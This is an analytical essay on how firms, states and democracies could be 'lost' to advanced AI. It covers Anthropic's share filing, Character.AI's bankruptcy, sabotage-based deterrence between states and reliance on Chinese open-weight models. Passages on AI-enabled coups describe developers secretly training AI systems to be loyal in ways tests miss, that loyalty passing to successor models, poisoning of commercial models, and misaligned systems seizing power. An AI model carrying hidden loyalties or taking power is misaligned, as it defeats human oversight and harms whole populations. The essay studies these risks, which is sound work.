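By Mills's figures, Anthropic's risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The length is only weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, because shareholders can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, so lawyers have reason to include anything they can think of.

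### When a firm counts as lost

Insolvency, when the firm can't pay its debts, is the clearest loss criterion. A developer can become insolvent without any accident. According to Mills, Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments whatever the demand, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash before the share sale at $131 billion. If customers left for a rival's model, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

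The people who run a firm may also consider it lost if somebody else takes over its decisions. (This is separate from the scenario in which nobody can control an AI system.) The analyst has to say whose control counts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, that generally elects a majority of the board. It also describes a special share that gives a company organised by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If they did, the trustees would lose control of the firm while the founders kept it.

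A firm may also abandon its purpose while staying solvent under the same leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose. The purpose in its filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Harm to outsiders therefore counts directly under the law, but outsiders can't enforce the directors' duty because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue over it. The purpose is also too vague to serve as a loss criterion, since people could disagree about whether a company is still developing AI responsibly. A criterion such as "the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests" would be easier to check.

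None of these losses has to end the firm's service. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. It had settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell, license or otherwise dispose of all or nearly all its assets. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reported that the company had warned that the platform would shut down completely without a buyer.

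In early December, Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, the apps and the AI models, at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part of that bid. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. If the court approves, the old company will have lost its business, but its users will go on talking to the same characters. The reverse happened a year earlier, when the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Those users lost the service while the company stayed in business.

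The chief executive called the sale a successful outcome "for all of our stakeholders". Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block a sale because of what users had told the chatbots. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, Character.AI holds sensitive chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI has since said that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts and data. But the transfer that rescues the service may still harm adults who confided in a chatbot.

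A government that depends on an AI company should decide which of these it wants to protect. If hospitals rely on a model, the government can require a plan for handing the model to another operator, but it doesn't have to rescue the shareholders. Many countries already treat failing banks this way, moving the accounts to a sound bank and letting the owners take the loss.

### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

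Some AI developers argue that their survival matters to everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Such a developer can study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and advise governments from experience. This work takes money, so the firm also has to sell its models.

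This argument values the firm as a means and humanity as an end. It also makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. In June Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, objects in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that this statement is deliberately vague and that companies will not lead a slowdown.

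On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a sharper objection, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first, and rejects the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers also accuse Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, abandoning its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

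The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't both object to Anthropic's speed. Some signatories also run AI companies. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of broad distrust, but it doesn't show which step of Anthropic's argument the signatories reject.

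Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. A spokesperson, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This is at best a partial answer to the statement, because a company can have the best safeguards in the industry and still be racing, and the scaling policy no longer contained the pause commitments.

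### What would have to be true

A simple model shows which facts matter. Let f be the chance that the careful firm builds superhuman AI first, c the chance of catastrophe if it does, and r the chance of catastrophe if a rival does. With the firm in the race, the total risk is

f × c + (1 − f) × r

With invented figures of 30% for f, 5% for c and 10% for r, the total risk is 8.5%. If the rivals would be just as dangerous without the firm, the risk without it is 10%, so its presence helps. But competition may make the rivals hurry. If they would go more slowly without the firm, and the risk would then be only 8%, the firm makes the world more dangerous by taking part, although c is half of r. If the firm's example also leads the rivals to take precautions that lower r to 9%, the total falls to 7.8% and its presence helps again.

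The argument thus holds only if other developers would go ahead at much the same speed without the firm. This is plausible for a single company, since several American and Chinese companies are building advanced models. It is less plausible for all of them together, because governments could limit the whole industry, and developers influence whether they do. In October a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply of Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wants in law.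 A developer can't cite weak limits as a reason to keep racing to the extent that its own lobbying weakens them.

The firm must also be more careful than whoever would take its place. Anthropic says it is. Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said "neither company is acting responsibly". Both could be right, because a firm may be the most careful in its industry and still take unacceptable risks. Outside evaluators who test several companies' models and procedures are better placed to judge how careful each company is than the companies' spokespeople.

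The hardest claim to check is that the firm's good influence on its rivals outweighs the competition it adds, because nobody can observe the industry without the firm. Any estimate is partly guesswork, and people whose salaries depend on the answer should not be the only ones estimating.

Finally, the firm has to stay careful as the pressure grows. The February change to the scaling policy is evidence that it might not, as is the admission in the prospectus, quoted by Mills, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. However, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress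 by January doesn't satisfy him, and that the company urged federal pauses on training. The delay costs a newly listed company some revenue, so it is real evidence of restraint. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applies to general release, and a company can keep training and using models that it hasn't released.

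If these claims held, they would justify protecting the firm only as long as it served that purpose. OpenAI accepted this in principle in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A developer that relies on the argument should be able to say under what conditions it would step aside.

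### Policies that protect the firm

Both shareholders and the public gain when a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. A thief would get the company's most valuable asset and could remove the model's safeguards. The interests of shareholders and the public overlap less in staged release, in which a company first gives a new model to a few vetted users and widens access as it fixes problems. This limits the damage from early mistakes and the lawsuits that follow. But a company that protects only itself will stop waiting once another week of delay costs more in lost sales than it saves in expected liability.

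Liability limits widen the gap between what a precaution is worth to the company and what it is worth to society. If a law capped damages at $10 billion, the precaution in the earlier example would be worth only $10 million to the company, a fifth of its previous value, but still $1 billion to society. Developers can reply that without a cap no insurer will cover them and useful products will never appear. That is a reason to consider combining a cap with compulsory insurance or a public fund, either of which could compensate victims whom the company doesn't pay.

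A binding limit on development threatens the firm more directly. The firm could keep selling its existing models, but it may have committed to paying for computing power on the assumption that better models will bring in more revenue. A limit on one firm would be worst, since its customers could move to a rival. A limit on all firms at least preserves its place in the market, which helps explain why a developer may refuse to pause alone but still ask the government to make all developers pause.

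In the running case, a developer that wants to stay solvent would choose the fast national programme even without probability estimates. The programme offers public money and computing power and doesn't limit what the company may build. The company's shareholders would bear only a small part of the added danger of seizure or loss of control. A developer that cares most about corporate control would want to take part as a contractor, because a programme that absorbed its researchers and computers could end its independence sooner than the limit would. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing.

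A developer that puts its safety mission first has reason to choose the limit. Its case for building superhuman AI was that others would build it anyway, and a verified limit would stop them. It could still oppose the limit if it expected a rival to cheat undetected, but then it should say how likely it thinks that is and what kind of inspection would change its mind.

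## Taking the state as the unit

In the running case, a government chooses what to protect, and most governments would say they are protecting the state. "State" can mean at least four things: a territory whose rulers take no orders from outside, the people currently in office, the constitutional order (the rules on who gets office and what they may do with it), or the population.

A country can lose any one of these and keep most of the rest. Voters regularly replace a government without harming anything else. In 1992 Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which ended the constitutional order but left him in office and Peru independent. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and most Poles survived under foreign rule.

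Protecting a state can mean protecting its sovereignty or its people, and Cambodia shows how much the two can differ. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge government killed or starved about a fifth of its people, while the country kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. Vietnam then invaded and installed a puppet government, which ended most of the killing. An analyst who protects Cambodia's sovereignty would date the start of the catastrophe to the invasion, almost four years later than an analyst who protects Cambodians would.

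### What has counted as the end of a state

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who has studied how often states die, defines state death in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's "formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". By this criterion, a state can lose its sovereignty without any change to its borders. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, for example, as violent state deaths.

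By Fazal's figures, a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945. The world had roughly a third as many states then as now, so the average state had about a 1 in 200 chance of disappearing each year. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Her later book, *State Death*, gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States upheld. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, she described that norm as "now crumbling" in an essay excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025).

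Fazal's statistics showed only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. States that lay between two rivals were more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the country in the middle, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a much wider definition, counting any territory that state-like bodies control, whether or not other governments recognise them. By this definition, Somalia died in 1991 although no foreign power took it over. Recognition can be a poor guide to control. In the E-International Relations interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), Fazal says that breakaway Somaliland sometimes exerts more sovereignty over its territory than the government it wants to leave. Lemke also finds that strong states are as likely to die as weak ones.

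These results weaken the case that a country must lead in AI to survive. Many weak states have lasted since 1945, partly because stronger ones held back, and a government might protect its independence as well by strengthening that restraint as by building better models. The usual reply is that superhuman AI would break the pattern. It may, since no state in either study had anything like it, but the historical record can't support that forecast.

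The same goes for the claim that coercion would be permanent. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, Poland after more than a century, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. A rival with superhuman AI might be able to prevent any country from coming back by breaking up every resistance movement before it got started. An analyst who counts coercion as an irreversible loss is assuming that the rival could do this.

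### RAND's five problems

RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, has produced one of the best-known analyses of advanced AI from the state's point of view. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote it in 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony on the paper, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. The five problems are these:

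1. AGI might suddenly give the first country to have it a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves a rival unable to retaliate.
2. It might change what makes countries powerful, for instance by making the size of the workforce matter less than the number of computers.
3. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making a pathogen or a cyberweapon.
4. It might act with enough independence to count as a player on the world stage itself.
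5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world unstable, as countries rush to be first or fear that a rival is about to be.

According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed in a later talk that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first gives every rival a reason to hurry. Sharing the technology with rivals to calm them could give access to more people who want to make a pathogen.

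The wonder weapon may not be the most important of the five, though officials are likely to find it the most gripping. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technology and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months matters less than how well a country uses AI over twenty years, and the case for a sprint is weaker.

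All five problems concern threats to a country's security and standing. The fourth is loss of control, in which the AI system appears as something like a new foreign power. None of the five involves a government using AI against its own citizens.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes a policy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as the threats to national security. They want to restrict terrorists' access to AI chips and dangerous models, and they want the state to adopt AI quickly to prevent economic and military decline. They also describe a standoff between rival states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine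 of mutual assured destruction.

If one state starts a project to build superhuman AI and use it to dominate the others, its rivals are better off stopping it. They may not survive if the project escapes control, and they will be at the mercy of whoever owns the AI if it succeeds. They can start by spying on the developers, then secretly tamper with training data or weights so that the model turns out worse than expected. If that fails, they can openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, bomb the data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

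No defence can currently keep hypersonic missiles away from a data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and to insiders bribed or blackmailed by a rival. The first state therefore expects sabotage and either does not start the project or lets inspectors in to prove that it isn't building anything dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists, whether or not governments have noticed.

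Whether a state would really be deterred depends on how certain the sabotage is and how much it hurts. Let V be what the state expects to gain from success, K what it loses if its rivals attack, and q the chance that they manage to stop the project. It will hold back only if q × K is greater than (1 − q) × V, which means

q > V / (V + K)

In nuclear deterrence, K, the loss a state risks, is the destruction of the country. If that is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of retaliation is about enough to deter an attack. Under MAIM, rivals may destroy only some data centres. If the data centres are worth a ninth of what the project would win, the project remains a good bet unless rivals have a more than 90% chance of stopping it. Rivals could raise K by threatening something more valuable, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but this brings them closer to an ordinary war between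 nuclear powers.

Timing is another difficulty. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually and can look much like a company improving its chatbot. Rivals who act early will attack businesses that threatened nobody, but if they wait too long, sabotage will no longer work. The three authors would answer with transparency. They propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, and they think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. This is a fair answer as long as dangerous AI needs huge, visible data centres, but it gets weaker as developers learn to do the same work on fewer chips.

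Sabotage also only delays a project, since the engineers can start again from a backup. The paper largely accepts this, saying that the stalemate is unlikely to last for decades and that states should use it to agree on verification. To limit escalation, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, develop cyberattacks so as not to need missiles, and put data centres far from cities. These are sensible precautions for states that have already decided to threaten each other. I find the strategy more convincing as a warning about what a race would provoke than as a plan for stability, because its main deterrent is weakest when a government thinks the prize is enormous.

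### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on a less dramatic danger. American companies have been building products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

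The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen say Chinese developers now sell at a loss with state support and have begun asking some large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. They also say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

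The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so a cut-off would deprive it only of newer versions. Replacing such models can take months of work, according to the chairmen, while replacing Huawei's equipment took years. But companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products, so officials may find it harder to locate than a radio on a tower.

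Much of the rest concerns theft and how far China trails the United States. The chairmen cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. In April, Mahmood, a witness before the select committee, estimated that China was about seven months behind. The chairmen now say the gap in cybersecurity is less than six months. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer found it about as good at this as an American model whose maker had judged it too dangerous to release five months earlier.

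Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That danger comes from the model's skill and its open weights, and it would be the same if Zhipu were based in the United States. Yet the committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the alternative they have in mind is also open-weight. It would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could strip its safeguards just as cheaply. The developer's nationality matters a great deal to an analyst who protects the state, but for one who protects the customers of a hospital or a bank, it matters much less than what the model can do.

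In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Each company that switches to a cheap model keeps the savings but bears hardly any of the harm from the national dependence it adds to. The same gap between private and public interests appears when a developer weighs the risk of an accident, and it is a good reason for the government to take an interest.

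The urgency of the rivalry depends on what the rival wants. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the select committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI. If he is right, China may not be racing to build AGI, and an American programme to build it first might lead China to start.

### Harms that recede

In late September and early October, an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The chairmen call this "an early warning" for the United States. An analyst trying to protect people wherever they live would count the breach as a harm already done. States tend to record foreign victims in their risk registers as evidence of what might happen at home, or as a diplomatic problem.

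Abuse of power at home also gets less attention, because the analyst usually treats the government as the protector. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" and that this would transform government at home. But they present it as a result of one state's monopoly on superhuman AI, and their list of threats to a country's security does not include its own government. If the police used AI to track opposition politicians, this would not weaken the country's borders or armed forces, and the analyst might even see it as an improvement in state capacity.

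### Preferred policies

Analysts who protect the state tend to recommend the following:

- Control over chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes licences that record the location of every high-end AI chip, inspections to catch smuggling, and chips that shut down if someone takes them across an unauthorised border.
- Protection of model weights against spies. The House Select Committee on China also wants developers to train all frontier models inside the United States.
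- Domestic supply, including chip factories that reduce reliance on Taiwan and the American open-weight models that the House report calls for.
- Limits on foreign AI. The House report recommends an inventory of the AI components in products and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.
- Faster military use of AI, so that the armed forces don't fall behind.
- Conditions on partners. The select committee would require countries that benefit from American AI to refuse military agreements with China.
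- The means to spy on a rival's most dangerous projects and, if necessary, disable them.

Some of these measures conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours easier immigration for AI scientists and points out that a large share of the top researchers on any American superintelligence project would be Chinese nationals. Tight security could drive away the people the country's lead depends on. An inventory of AI components seems more worthwhile, since it costs little and would be useful wherever the models came from.

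### Lower safety thresholds

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a government makes itself less secure when it relaxes its safety standards to stay ahead of China. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They accept the state's security as a goal but object to how AI developers propose to pursue it.

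Their historical model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people already accept in everyday life. He thought that experts should estimate a technology's risks and that, in a democracy, the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept.

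Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West say that developers have filled the gap with their own standards and have used the race with China to justify quick adoption. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment have to show how often it fails at a particular job. The strictest of four common grades allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. Aviation authorities likewise certify each aircraft design against specific requirements. AI companies mostly report scores on general tests, from which a commander can learn little about how often a model will misidentify a vehicle in fog.

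Unreliable AI systems damage the state in two ways. First, they make mistakes in battle. Khlaaf and West cite Israel's use of AI models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, a language in which such models have performed poorly. Second, the systems give enemies more to attack. Military systems are often built on the same commercial models that the public uses, so an enemy who plants corrupted text on the internet may be able to influence a model before the army buys it.

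Their doubt that AI's military capabilities are more than hype has become hard to maintain now that a freely available model can build a cyberattack by itself. Their argument about reliability still holds, because a highly capable model can still fail unpredictably, and failures by a capable system do more harm.

The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that a safety standard should account for the danger of going without the system. A failure rate of one in a hundred would be unacceptable in a chemical plant. But soldiers under drone attack are safer with an air-defence system that fails that often than with none, and a stricter standard might leave them without one for another three years. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a modern force without AI "would be outmatched", though they say so while explaining how armies could drift into depending on systems they don't control. Cold War history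 also gives Khlaaf and West less support than they suggest. The United States set strict limits for its power stations, but until 1968 it kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, and some of them crashed.

This reply can justify a looser standard only for someone who knows the failure rate. A military commander who has seen only general test scores can't tell whether the new system is safer than the old one, or safer than having no system. So Khlaaf and West are right about testing, even if their thresholds are too strict.

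The reply also fails for the worst accidents. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that rivalry could push officials to accept a risk of losing control of AI above 10%, which is more than 30,000 times as high. Being outmatched is a poor reason to take that risk, because losing control would destroy every state, including the one the officials were trying to defend.

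### Ranking the three scenarios

The three scenarios in the running case affect the four meanings of "state" differently.

| Meaning of "state" | Coercion | Seizure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory and sovereignty | Borders may remain, independence ends | Remains | Ends |
| Present government | May stay in office if it obeys | Ends, unless its own members seize power | Ends |
| Constitutional order | Remains on paper at most | Ends | Ends |
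| Population | Survives | Survives | Dies |

Officials who talk about national security usually mean sovereignty. If loss is defined as the end of independent decision-making, coercion and loss of control tie for the worst outcome, since each ends the country's independence completely. If the fast national programme, compared with the limit, lowers the probability of coercion by a and raises the probability of loss of control by b, it protects sovereignty better whenever a is greater than b. An official who thinks the rival is close and the technology fairly manageable will choose the programme.

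For an analyst who protects the population, coercion is bad but people survive it. If coercion is a tenth as bad as everyone's death, the programme is worth choosing only if a is more than ten times b. The two analysts can agree on both probabilities and still choose different policies, even though both would say they are protecting the country.

The rival's response also affects the sum. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a national crash programme because satellites would spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. If sabotage or war is the likely result, a shrinks and the programme loses much of its appeal, even for an analyst who cares only about sovereignty. The three also reject a voluntary pause, which they think states would break in secret. But the limit in the running case has inspectors, and the threat of sabotage could help deter the signatories from cheating. On the paper's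 reasoning, the limit is the better choice for a state that wants to stay independent.

Seizure ranks last in either case. It leaves the country independent, so an official who protects only sovereignty has no reason to spend anything on preventing it. Members of the present government might even gain from a seizure if they carried it out.

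## Taking democratic institutions as the unit

An official who protects only the state's independence will rank a seizure of power last among the risks, but an analyst who protects democratic institutions will rank it much higher. These institutions are the arrangements through which people govern themselves: elections that the government can lose, courts whose rulings it obeys, a legislature that can refuse its demands, a press free to publish what the government would rather hide, and citizens' actual power to change policy. That power is the hardest of these to observe, and without it the others do little to let people govern themselves.

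An analyst checking East Germany against a list of democratic institutions would have found nearly all of them. The country had elections, courts, a parliament with several parties and a constitution that promised free expression. But only one parliamentary vote before 1989 was not unanimous, the 1972 vote on abortion.

Rulers keep such forms because keeping them is easy and abolishing them invites resistance. Whether the forms work depends largely on people outside them. A court has no troops, so a ruling against the government takes effect only if officials carry it out. A legislature can hold back a budget only if the clerks who pay out the money wait for its vote. If those officials and clerks lose their jobs to software that follows the government's orders, the court and the legislature can still meet and hold all their legal powers without any means of using them.

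A usable criterion for loss therefore has to refer to how institutions function. One candidate is that democratic institutions are lost when citizens can no longer remove the government or reverse its major policies by lawful means. An analyst can apply this by looking for cases where an institution made the government accept an outcome it didn't want. For example, the government may have left office after losing an election, obeyed an unwelcome court ruling, or dropped a bill after a newspaper exposed its contents. A popular and law-abiding government may go years without such a defeat, so the absence of defeats is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the institutions are lost.

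### What the indicators can detect

The best-known measures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who score over 600 attributes of democracy. The project's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections and the freedoms around them with civil liberties and checks on the executive.

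Expert judgement can detect a loss of function that a count of elections would miss. Nord and colleagues report that the score for legislative constraints on the executive in the United States fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years. The electoral components stayed stable, and Congress kept its members and legal powers throughout.

Even these figures depend on a choice of unit. Democracy in 2025 was back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but to its 1978 level if every person counts equally, because several very populous countries have become less democratic.

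Expert judgement can also be wrong. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that pessimistic experts might be scoring countries too low, though they could not rule out a decline that only judgement can detect. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* describes a partial test using Bright Line Watch's surveys of political scientists. Respondents who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This is evidence against a bias specific to V-Dem's coders, but all the experts could be too pessimistic.

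Another approach is to record events. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) gives the examples of anti-democratic public statements by a chief executive and protests in support of democracy. Other analysts can check these records more easily than a score, although someone still has to decide which statements count as anti-democratic.

All these measures mainly record what governments have already done. A president who has gained the means to ignore the courts, but hasn't yet used them, may keep a good score until he does. To see the danger earlier, an analyst needs to know who commands the country's AI systems and which jobs those systems have taken over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces. They also propose tracking the complexity of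 legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

Citizens' power over policy needs its own measure. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions with what people of different incomes wanted, and found that average citizens had little influence independent of the rich and organised interests. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Repeating the comparison every few years could still show whether policy was moving away from what people at all income levels want.

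### Seizure by a small group

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, enough members had got inside to vote against the decree. They succeeded partly because many soldiers moved slowly and some officers held back from dragging lawmakers out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, ask what happens when a would-be ruler no longer needs such people. The route to power has several steps:

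1. A few people at an AI company or in a government gain sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.
2. They make the systems loyal to themselves. A head of state might do this openly, by ordering military AI that obeys only him. A developer might do it secretly, by training in a loyalty that tests don't reveal. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
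3. The systems take over work that soldiers, police and officials used to do, so that fewer people are in a position to refuse.
4. The group strikes. It might use robot forces or cyberattacks, or an elected leader might dismantle one check after another.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. If a plot needs n people, and each has a probability r of refusing or informing on it, the chance that all of them go along is

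(1 − r)ⁿ

If a coup plot needs fifty people and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 8%. With five people, it is about 77%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, whereas in real coups people watch one another and often change sides together, but a plotter who needs fewer accomplices still has fewer people who might refuse.

There is good evidence that refusals by soldiers and officials can stop coups, and South Korea is one of many cases. Nobody has yet replaced soldiers and officials with AI to take power, so the rest of the argument is a forecast. Like an officer, an AI supplier can sometimes refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did over mass domestic surveillance, but the government can look for a more compliant supplier.

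Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make perhaps the best objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they argue that even human-level AI doesn't promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, a ruler would still need many people to run a country, and those people could deliberately delay carrying out his orders. This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could rule alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that he could take power, since for that he only has to get past the people who might stop him in the first few weeks. After that he can recruit officials by paying and intimidating them, as dictators always have.

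A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system, one with goals its users didn't intend, could therefore easily take power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would turn an attempted seizure into loss of control, so an analyst shouldn't treat coups and loss of control as independent risks.

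### Gradual disempowerment

Democracy could also stop working without anyone plotting against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep governments and economies in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these systems cannot function without them. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and have often had to offer schools and political rights in return.

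In their account, AI removes this second kind of influence step by step. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs. Tax revenue then comes more from AI profits and less from wages. Governments replace officials, police and soldiers to save money and to keep up with rival states. Politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Citizens still vote, but the government has less to lose by disappointing them.

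American taxes show how large the change could be. In 2024 individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of federal revenue. If most of that depends on people working, a strike that stopped half of all paid work would cost the government up to 40% of its revenue while it lasted. If human work supplied only a tenth of revenue, the same strike would cost 5%, even though the legal right to strike would be unchanged.

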